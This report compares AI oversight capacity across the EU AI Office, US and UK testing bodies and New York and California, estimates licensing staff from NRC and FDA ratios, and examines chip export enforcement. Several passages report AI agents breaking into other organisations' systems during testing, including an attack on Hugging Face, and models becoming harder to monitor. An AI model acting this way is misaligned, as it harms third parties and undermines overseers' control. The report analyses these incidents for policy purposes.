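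The number who supervise frontier models is therefore probably between 38 and 72. The safety team, which deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, has 38 people, only slightly more than METR employs to test models for a narrower set of risks. If they concentrated on the 5 to 10 largest developers, as Belfield expected regulators to do, about four to eight people would supervise each one. The compliance team has a broader job, handling copyright and documentation for dozens of companies. The Office must also enforce bans on certain uses of AI and the labelling of AI-generated content for some systems.

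The Office may gain another 38 staff, but they had not joined when enforcement began. McNeil said they would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, though, the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Some of the new staff may not work on frontier models. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, requests resources for the Office to supervise certain AI systems and run a test environment for companies, according to the text that the Council of the EU published. If the 38 posts come from that request, frontier supervision might gain fewer than 38 people.

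A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on GPAI models can report suspected violations to it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These reports help a small office find cases without much staff time, though someone still has to read and check them.

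The AI Act also requires providers of very capable models to have external experts test those models. This reduces the testing the Office must do itself, but the Office still has to judge the experts' tests.

### What the EU has done with its powers so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about security, external testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The compliance team has 34 people, so the second set alone covers nearly one company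 per employee, in addition to the team's other work.

A company that gives an incorrect or misleading answer to these requests risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The companies that received the safety questions replied, and the Office was still analysing their replies in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

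By then the Office had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In the most serious case, more than 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

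OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the July incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November, however, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. More staff in Brussels could chase late reports, but they couldn't obtain information that a developer doesn't have.

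Some press reports overstated how far the Office's response had progressed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the Office was investigating the two companies. Virkkunen described the requests in November as a first step that a formal investigation could follow. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. As of late November, the only known formal actions were requests for information, and civil-society groups were urging the Commission to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

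That is not necessarily a sign of weakness, because the powers took effect less than four months ago. The Office has so far shown that it can question many companies at once. It hasn't yet had to defend a fine or evaluate a frontier model against the developer's wishes, and either could occupy much of the safety team for months.

### New York, California and the comparison

New York opened its registry of large AI developers in November. The companies it covers must register by 1 January and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The office that runs the scheme is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can probably borrow lawyers and investigators from the department, but people who understand frontier models will be harder to find there.

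In California, the Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue violators. Neither state's law currently requires a team that can test a model, and Newsom's November proposals would leave most of California's testing to licensed auditors.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Legal powers over developers | Access to unreleased models |
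|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | Probably 80 or fewer | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | None | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | About $80–90 million, inferred from press comparisons | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | 145, of whom about 72 in enforcement teams, including 38 in AI safety | No separate figure reported | Can demand documents and model access, order corrections, impose fines and restrict sales in the EU | Can demand access to evaluate a model; lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents during testing |
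| New York | Not reported | Not reported | Registration, safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $3 million | No testing programme reported |
| California | Not reported | Not reported | Safety frameworks and incident reports, with court penalties | No testing programme reported; auditors would test under the November proposals |

### What voluntary testing can do

The American and British bodies depend on developers' cooperation and have received a good deal of it. The American centre examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. It studies, for example, whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix it before release, and the rest of the government gets an early warning of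 what the model can do.

Developers benefit too, since they get expert testing and a better relationship with the government. Testing models takes much the same skills as reviewing a licence application, so a country that adopted licensing could start its review team with people who have already tested several generations of frontier models, instead of hiring from scratch.

A company that volunteers access can also limit it. It can choose which version to provide and how much time testers have, and it can release the model whatever they find. The Associated Press says OpenAI and Anthropic can likewise restrict the access of the private evaluators they have promoted, or stop using their services.

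The government can also ignore the testers' results. The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline in June. The results apparently had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. A licensing regime would need a rule connecting test results to decisions, or the government could ignore the results of even a much larger testing team.

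Testing before release also comes late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing its models, so a government test scheduled just before release wouldn't have prevented the attack. To catch such a problem, officials would need access during training and internal use, and probably a way to monitor the agents.

Agents also make testing more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so the tester has to review every step. For an agent that works for days, the record of those steps would be very large. There is also still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

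### The tasks that none of these bodies can perform

The EU AI Office comes closest to having full enforcement powers. It can receive declarations, review them, investigate and impose sanctions. New York can receive declarations and penalise companies that don't file them. But none of these bodies can make a developer wait for permission before training a model.

Ansari found that the American, British and EU authorities also lack an independent way to check a developer's FLOP figure. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several researchers ask the EU to develop one, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Until the EU has one, the Office would probably discover a false figure only through a whistleblower or an inconsistency in the documents.

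A compute cap would require work even further from what these bodies do now. They don't keep a register of AI chips, station inspectors at data centres or search for undeclared sites. Their staff are mostly model testers, lawyers and policy officials, and a larger budget for the same work wouldn't change that. Even the $100 million Obernolte has in mind would not give the American centre the right to enter a building.

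None of today's AI bodies could be sure of stopping a training run. The EU's strongest sanction is to shut a company out of its market, which could be extremely costly for a developer that sells there. But a developer in another country could accept the loss and keep training, and the sanction would not affect a secret project that has nothing to sell in Europe.

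## How many people do the NRC and the FDA need to license, and what would that imply for AI?

Two American agencies routinely make companies wait for permission, a power no AI body yet has over developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides who may build and run a nuclear reactor, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Both publish enough about their staff and workload for a rough estimate of how many people each decision takes. Those ratios are a starting point for estimating how many staff an American AI licensing body would need, although AI differs from reactors and drugs in ways that could raise or lower the number.

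### How the NRC licenses a reactor

The NRC's most recent large case is Kemmerer 1, TerraPower's 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming. The reactor uses liquid sodium as its coolant instead of water, and the agency hadn't approved a commercial non-light-water reactor in more than 40 years, according to Power Magazine. That novelty makes the case a better guide to AI than a routine application would be.

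NRC staff start work before a company applies. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* sets aside 18 full-time equivalents (FTE) for early discussions with 13 prospective applicants. TerraPower filed its application in March 2024, and NRC staff spent about six weeks checking whether it was complete enough to review before accepting it on 21 May.

The technical review has two parts, one on safety and one on the environment. Reviewers read the application, audit the calculations behind it and send the company questions. TerraPower committed to answer the first round of questions within 30 days and any second round within 45. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, then reviewed the new safety issues and reported in November 2025, according to Exchange Monitor.

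The NRC then held a mandatory hearing. Nobody contested the application, so the agency's commissioners presided and considered only written material. They had to decide whether the staff's review was adequate to support the permit (NRC, 2025), so the hearing is partly a check on the reviewers. The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, just over 23 months after TerraPower applied.

TerraPower may now build the reactor, but it needs a separate licence to operate it. (The NRC also offers a combined licence that covers construction and operation.) Inspectors check the construction. Once a reactor is running, resident inspectors work at the plant full time, and specialists visit from the NRC's four regional offices. The agency combines their findings with performance figures that the operator reports. It also stages mock attacks to test whether the guards could stop intruders.

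### What one review took

In June 2024 the NRC estimated that the Kemmerer review would take 27,000 staff hours and $4 million in contractor work, not counting the hearing (NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024)). The review took 18 months instead of the planned 27 and used 11% fewer resources than estimated, according to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*.

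If the saving applied evenly, staff spent about 24,000 hours. If a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, after leave, training and meetings, the review took 16 person-years, or about 11 people working for a year and a half. At the NRC's full-cost rate of $318 an hour, the contractors' share would add about seven person-years, for a total somewhat over 20.

The agency's plans for 2027 suggest a lower figure. It budgets 49 FTE for seven construction-permit reviews, which is seven FTE per review for the year, or about 10 person-years over 18 months. Several of those reviews will start or finish partway through the year, so this probably understates the staff time a full review takes.

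Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that TerraPower spent a million staff hours on preparation, about 40 for each hour that NRC staff spent. The NRC needs far fewer hours because the applicant has to prove that the reactor is safe. Reviewers look for errors and gaps in the proof and don't have to design a reactor themselves.

A second review of a similar design can take much less time and far fewer resources. When the NRC reviewed Kairos Power's Hermes 2 reactor, it reused environmental information from its review of Hermes 1. The Hermes 2 review took 10 months and used 43% fewer resources than estimated, while the Hermes 1 review took 18 months and used 6% fewer than estimated.

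The NRC spent these hours, but a careful review may need a different number. A presidential order in May 2025 pushed the agency towards 18-month deadlines, and some senators have asked whether a shrinking NRC can keep up its standards (Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026)). More reviewers wouldn't remove every delay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) identifies the main limits on licensing capacity as the safety evaluation, the environmental statement and the mandatory hearing. The hearing depends on a handful of commissioners, however many engineers the agency has.

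### How many people the NRC has per reactor

The NRC asked Congress for $892 million and 2,606 full-time equivalent staff (FTE) for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Its actual staff is probably smaller than that after recent departures. In mid-2026, the agency expected to use about 2,453 of the 2,802 FTE budgeted for fiscal 2026, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

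The NRC has 27 people for each of the 95 power reactors it expects to oversee. That is too high for a comparison with AI, because the agency also regulates hospitals' radioactive materials, fuel factories and nuclear waste. The part of the agency that handles operating reactors has 1,276 FTE, or 13 per reactor, though the true figure is a little lower because this part also covers 29 smaller facilities, such as research reactors. Inspection of operating power reactors takes 280 FTE, just under three per reactor. Many plants have more than one reactor, so if each plant has two resident inspectors, there are fewer than 190 resident inspectors in total. The rest of the 280 would be visiting inspectors and support staff.

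A licensing agency also needs staff besides its reviewers and inspectors. In the NRC's reactor safety programme, 918 of 1,582 people work on licensing or oversight. The others include managers, researchers, trainers and people who write rules. The agency also has 542 people in central services such as finance and computing, about 27 for every 100 in its programmes. Including a proportional share of these central staff, the NRC has about 2.2 employees for each one who licenses or oversees reactors.

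### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company that wants to test a new drug in people first files an investigational new drug application, which includes laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days. Testing usually begins with a small trial to check safety and ends with large trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA can halt a trial at any point if patients seem to be in danger.

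If the results are good, the company applies to sell the drug. The FDA assigns a team that includes doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists. The doctors judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the statisticians rerun the analysis of the trial data, and the chemists check how the company makes the drug. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. These periods start 60 days after the company applies, so the limits are about 12 and eight months from the application. The agency met the standard deadline for 96% of applications in fiscal 2024.

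The FDA may inspect a drug's factory before approving the drug, and it inspects periodically afterwards. Its Office of Inspections and Investigations does this work separately from the reviewers, but the drug inspections appear in the drug programme's budget because FDA budget documents are organised by programme (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One inspection is often not enough. When inspectors returned to drug companies with significant violations in fiscal 2025, only 44% of the visits found progress towards compliance, which was above the FDA's target of 40%.

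The FDA also covers food, tobacco, medical devices and animal medicines, so its total staff is a poor measure of how many people licensing needs. The programme for human drugs has a budget of $2.5 billion and 6,929 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2026, down from 8,057 staff a year earlier. Fees on prescription drugs fund about 2,854 of those positions, which are the nearest equivalent to a licensing staff, although many of the other employees review generic drugs.

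If, for illustration, the FDA received 150 applications a year for new prescription drugs, it would have 19 fee-funded employees for each one. At 100 applications the figure would be 29, and at 200 it would be 14. These employees also read trial plans, meet companies and follow drugs already on sale, so 19 person-years covers supervising a steady flow of new drugs, and reviewing a single application takes less.

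The number of staff per company is harder to interpret. The FDA's drug programme would match the NRC's 13 people per reactor if it oversaw about 520 companies, but it oversees far more manufacturers, and many of them make only a few old and well-understood products.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRC inspection staff per power reactor | 280 ÷ 95 | 2.9 |
| NRC operating-reactor staff per power reactor | 1,276 ÷ 95 | 13 |
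| NRC staff time for the Kemmerer review, without contractors | 24,000 hours ÷ 1,500 | 16 person-years |
| FDA fee-funded prescription-drug staff per application | 2,854 ÷ 150 (assumed) | 19 |

### What carries over to AI

Both agencies give permission in stages. The NRC approves construction and then operation, while the FDA allows trials and then sales. An AI regulator could approve a training run and then the release. The stages matter because risks can appear between them, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

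AI licensing would also put the burden of proof on the developer, who could pay for most of the testing and documentation, as TerraPower did for its engineering. Reviewers could then concentrate on weak points, but they would still need to run some tests themselves because a developer chooses which results to include.

The small number of companies greatly reduces the number of inspectors needed. At the NRC's ratio of about three inspection staff per reactor, 10 frontier developers would need 30. A developer is much more complicated than one reactor, with several data centres and many training runs under way, but even 10 inspectors per developer would total 100.

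Frequent model releases, though, would increase the number of reviews. A reactor's licence lasts for decades, so the NRC can put 16 person-years into the first review. An AI developer may release several models a year, and an 18-month review of one model would still be under way after the company had moved on to later ones. Similar models might take less work to review, as Hermes 2 did, if reviewers could rely on earlier findings about the developer's security and testing practices. But they couldn't assume that a new model had the same dangerous abilities as the old one.

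Test methods are a bigger difference. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with people who didn't, and statisticians can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. No equivalent trial exists for whether an AI model would help someone attack a power grid or act against its operator's instructions. Testers who find no such behaviour may have used the wrong prompts or given the model too little time. An AI licensing body would have to base decisions on its tests while still improving them.

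Regulators can handle some novelty. The NRC developed most of its rules around water-cooled reactors, and it issued a guide to reviewing designs like TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in March 2024, the same month the company applied. But sodium-cooled reactors have a long history, and engineers can calculate how the coolant will behave. Even so, the NRC plans 134 FTE for reactor research in 2027. An AI regulator might need a larger share of its staff for research, at least in its first years.

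The third difference is that AI systems change after approval. A drug's active ingredient stays the same, whereas developers keep training a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards. Reactors also change, and the NRC predicts 522 licence amendments and exemptions for operating reactors in 2027, more than five per reactor. It budgets 102 FTE for a group of tasks that includes them. Even if those people did nothing else, each change would take only about 0.2 person-years, a small fraction of the time a new review takes.

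Reviewing each change takes little work only if engineers can predict what the change will do. If an operator replaces a pump, reviewers can usually work out which safety systems are affected and ignore the rest. A little extra training can alter an AI model's behaviour in areas the developer wasn't trying to change, and the developer may only find out by testing. An AI regulator could still use short reviews for minor updates, but it would sometimes misjudge which updates are minor.

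### A staffing estimate for an American AI licensing body

A simple formula combines these pieces:

Staff = (developers × resident inspectors + reviews a year × person-years per review) × overhead

Here a resident inspector is a government employee who works inside a developer's offices and follows its training runs, tests and internal use of models. Overhead is the total staff divided by the number of inspectors and reviewers. As a starting case, take 10 developers with four residents each, and 30 reviews a year at three person-years each, and double the result for legal and support work:

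(10 × 4 + 30 × 3) × 2 = 260

Nobody has licensed AI, so these inputs are estimates. The figure of 10 developers is the top of Belfield's range of 5 to 10, and there would be 30 reviews a year if each developer submitted three models. The overhead of 2 is slightly below the NRC's 2.2.

Four residents, twice the number at a nuclear plant, is a judgement about how much there is to watch. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and four people working 40-hour weeks cover only 160, even before holidays. Four residents could therefore attend meetings and read logs during the day and take turns on call, but they couldn't watch a training run continuously.

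The three person-years per review are the least certain input, and are less than a fifth of what NRC staff spent on Kemmerer. Part of this gap is reasonable, because a model has no building site or river to assess, and the NRC thinks a standard environmental statement could save up to about 6,000 hours per reactor application. On the other hand, METR's 30 staff, who test for fewer risks, could complete only 10 reviews a year at this rate, even if they did nothing else.

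The low case assumes a body that covers only the five largest developers and does two reviews a year for each. Its reviewers mostly check outside testers' work, and another department provides many of its support services. In the high case, 15 developers submit five models a year each, reviewers repeat many of the tests, and the overhead rises to 2.5 because the body employs its own researchers to develop better tests.

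| Input | Low | Starting | High | Total staff if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 15 | 220–300 |
| Resident inspectors per developer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 220–300 |
| Reviews a year | 10 | 30 | 75 | 140–530 |
| Person-years per review | 2 | 3 | 6 | 200–440 |
| Overhead | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 195–325 |
| **Total staff** | **45** | **260** | **1,350** | |

The low and high totals are unlikely, because each would require every input to be at the same end of its range. The low total is close to the 38 people on the EU AI Office's safety team. The starting case needs about as many people as Britain's AI Security Institute, but it includes about 130 inspectors and reviewers, while the institute has about 90 technical staff. Even the high case needs less than a fifth as many people as the FDA's drug programme.

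Over these ranges, the number of reviews affects staffing the most. That number depends partly on the number of developers, which the table treats as a separate input. If each developer kept submitting three models a year, the regulator would need 130 staff for five developers and 390 for 15. Doubling the overhead would add more people than doubling any other input, but the NRC's figures give some reason to think the overhead is near 2, while the number of reviews is much less certain.

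Legislators would largely determine that number when they define which changes to a model need a new licence. Suppose developers submit 75 models and updates a year, and only 20 of these get a full review of three person-years. If the other 55 get a short review of half a person-year, which is more than twice the NRC's figure for a change to a reactor, the body would need 255 people, slightly fewer than in the starting case. If all 75 got a full review, it would need 530, or 275 more. But a bad rule for sorting submissions could let a dangerous update through with only a short review.

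### Deadlines and costs

The number of reviewers needed also depends on how many applications arrive at once, which an annual total doesn't show. A review that takes three person-years of work could occupy six people for six months or 36 people for one month. The voluntary scheme in the June executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model. If a licensing law kept that limit and five developers applied in the same month, the licensing body would need 180 reviewers at once, twice as many as the starting case provides for the year.

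The FDA, with a much larger staff, has had this problem on a smaller scale. Applications to sell drugs rose by 21% in fiscal 2023, and the drug centre missed one of its review deadlines, which the FDA attributes partly to the workload. An AI body could hire outside testers for busy months or ask developers to book reviews in advance. It could also let reviews run past the deadline, but companies would lose sales for every week they waited. Congress could extend the deadline, but developers would lobby against this.

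The NRC's budget request comes to about $342,000 per full-time-equivalent employee and the FDA's drug programme to about $365,000, including offices, travel and contracts. At those rates, 260 people would cost $89 million to $95 million a year. The low case would cost about $16 million, and the high case $460 million to $490 million.

The actual cost would probably be higher, because an AI body would have to buy a lot of computing time and compete for engineers with some of the best-paying companies. The formula also leaves out the work of finding developers who never apply, which requires investigators who track hardware rather than review applications.

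## What does export-control enforcement show about policing AI chips?

The United States already employs investigators who track hardware. They work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so its staff have four years' experience tracking valuable hardware that some buyers want to hide, which any compute cap would also involve.

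### How BIS handles an AI chip

The exporter starts by classifying the chip. Ansari writes that chips above certain performance thresholds fall under control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, and a company must apply for a licence to send one to a restricted destination. BIS staff screen the application against their watch lists and pass it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department makes its own recommendation, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

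BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without a decision. Approval can depend on conditions. A January 2026 rule allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but the applicant must show that the sale won't reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and a third party must test the product in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The screening condition leaves part of the policing to the buyer.

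BIS can also carry out an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is in the place and with the user the exporter named. Officers do a few of these checks before BIS decides on a licence, to find out whether the buyer is reliable. They do the rest after the goods arrive.

If something looks wrong, special agents investigate. They have law-enforcement powers, and the law also lets BIS run undercover operations and search goods at the border. BIS can fine companies on its own, while the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. BIS can also lead other agencies in putting a company on the Entity List, which takes less proof than a prosecution because officials need only reasonable grounds to believe that the company is a significant risk.

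### 299 enforcement positions for every controlled export

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) said the enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million a year. He said its resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions and $301 million in fiscal 2027. The 299 positions include analysts, so the unit has fewer than 299 agents, but Kessler didn't say how many. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, the request includes 290 more agents, almost as many as the unit's total positions now. It also includes 38 engineers, who would determine which items need a licence and testify in criminal cases.

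The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a whole has $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. That is $68 million less than it requested in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

It is hard to judge how many people BIS needs. Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but his request would little more than double it. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had last done a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a newer assessment, but didn't provide the model.

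| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement positions | 299 (669 requested for 2027) | Fiscal 2026 |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million ($301 million requested) | Fiscal 2026 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 (65 requested) | July 2026 |
| Licence applications processed | About 30,500 | Calendar 2025 |
| End-use checks | 54 before licensing, 1,786 after shipment | Fiscal 2025 |
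| Countries where BIS made checks | 73 | Fiscal 2025 |

The last three rows come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each did about 135 checks in the year, or nearly three a week. Kessler didn't say which countries each officer covers, but 12 officers for 73 countries is about six each.

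The licensing staff are stretched too. The division that reviews applications had 218 positions in fiscal 2024. Even if everyone there spent 1,500 hours a year only on reviews, each application would get less than 11 hours. NRC staff spent roughly 24,000 hours on the Kemmerer reactor, though most exports are much simpler than a reactor, and three other departments also spend time on the applications. Still, BIS made only about one pre-licence check for every 565 applications, so it has to take most of what it reads about a buyer on trust.

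All these people also handle exports that have nothing to do with AI. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigators obtained convictions in cases involving firearms, aircraft parts and drones, among others.

Meanwhile, the number of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. It also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is about a sixfold increase over two years, while BIS's enforcement positions grew by about a fifth, from 247 to 299.

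Enforcement staff don't have to grow as fast as computing power, because big buyers keep thousands of chips in one building. By May 2026, BIS had approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If the buyers kept 10,000 at each site, officers could inspect them all in 88 visits, equal to 5% of the post-shipment checks in fiscal 2025. But the host country would have to let the officers in, and each visit would show only where the chips were that day.

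### How many chips get past the controls

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate drew partly on press reports and partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which turned up 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 400 chips for single cards and 1,200 for servers, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips.

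Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites indictments and investigative reporting that point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists missed many more, and estimates the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. The median is much higher than CNAS's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, since CNAS covered a single year and counted chips instead of computing power.

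Trade statistics provide a rough independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling.

Even the low estimate is a problem for a compute cap. If someone could gather 290,000 H100-equivalents into clusters of 10,000, they would have 29 clusters, each able to exceed GPT-4's training computation in 100 days. The median estimate of 660,000 is only about 3% of the roughly 20 million chips in the world, so enforcers could account for 97% of them and still miss enough for dozens of large training runs.

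### How investigators found the smuggled chips

In the biggest case so far, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of the American company Super Micro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS agents were among the lead investigators.

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips electronically, describes two California export-control cases. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with exporting Nvidia chips to China over almost three years. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a server business on an indictment alleging that over $300 million of servers had also gone to China. Investigators had no signal from the chips themselves in either case, so they pieced together what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips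 had left.

In a smaller case from November 2025, the indictment alleges that four people exported about 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). None of the four had sought a licence, so the licensing staff would have had no application to examine.

Public documents can help as well. Reuters found in Chinese procurement records that a university on the Entity List since 2001 had bought two H200s from a local supplier in October 2026, as AI Policy Daily reports. (Two chips are of little use for frontier training, though the same records revealed purchases and rentals by other universities with military links.)

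These methods can support a prosecution, but they are slow. A violator could finish several large training runs before investigators had a case, and a later conviction wouldn't undo them. Enforcing a cap would require investigators who could act on a suspicion before the paperwork was complete.

BIS has become tougher on the companies it catches. Fines and other penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a $95 million settlement with the design-software company Cadence made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties, so the annual total depends heavily on a few large cases. That weakens Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument to Congress, reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Small diversions may matter just as much to a cap and bring in little in fines.

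### Too few people, or no decision?

More agents wouldn't have changed BIS's largest decisions about AI chips in 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000 of them. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures in November, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to China's military.

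It isn't clear how many of these chips arrived. The released records marked the orders as not shipped, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), but the records run only to May. Legis1 described a House hearing on 14 July as the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them, and that its licences had strict conditions and covered limited volumes.

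If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have exceeded Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025, since an H200 has at least the computing power of an H100. These exports would have been legal, so agents couldn't have stopped them.

The Entity List provides stronger evidence of a political choice. BIS added 465 parties in 2023 and 142 in 2025. It then added none between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. By mid-November this was already the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. The administration held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that it had flagged as security risks, because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed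 cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Staff had already identified these companies, so a bigger enforcement unit would only have added to the number waiting to be listed.

Axios reported that President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted carrying it out. According to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, Axios's six unnamed senior sources said Lutnick had warned of a trade war with China. Axios also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay. A Commerce spokesperson denied this and didn't immediately comment on the other allegations. Trump later backed Lutnick.

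The Megaspeed case mostly fits this pattern. Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring for diverted chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked firms 18 months after the request for records. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and officials sometimes have good reasons to wait during a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

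Even then, people disagreed about what the listing covered. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it lacked the usual footnote extending the ban to foreign-made products that contain American technology. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

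Staff shortages do matter elsewhere. Kessler said his enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle, and some of those leads may concern chips that are still in transit. But the slowdown in licensing had several causes. BIS took an average of 38 days to process each of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). In 2025 it took 62 days, with about a fifth fewer applications. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) notes that staff turnover and a government shutdown contributed to the delays. Licensing officers were also told early in 2025 to suspend all processing for a time, and BIS says it no longer automatically approves risky applications.

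Some problems can be fixed without more staff or new political orders. For example, a shared database would help licence reviewers more than extra colleagues would. BIS writes reports on how risky foreign buyers are, but it keeps them on a classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know when a report exists. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start the dispute procedure, which would let them see the information.

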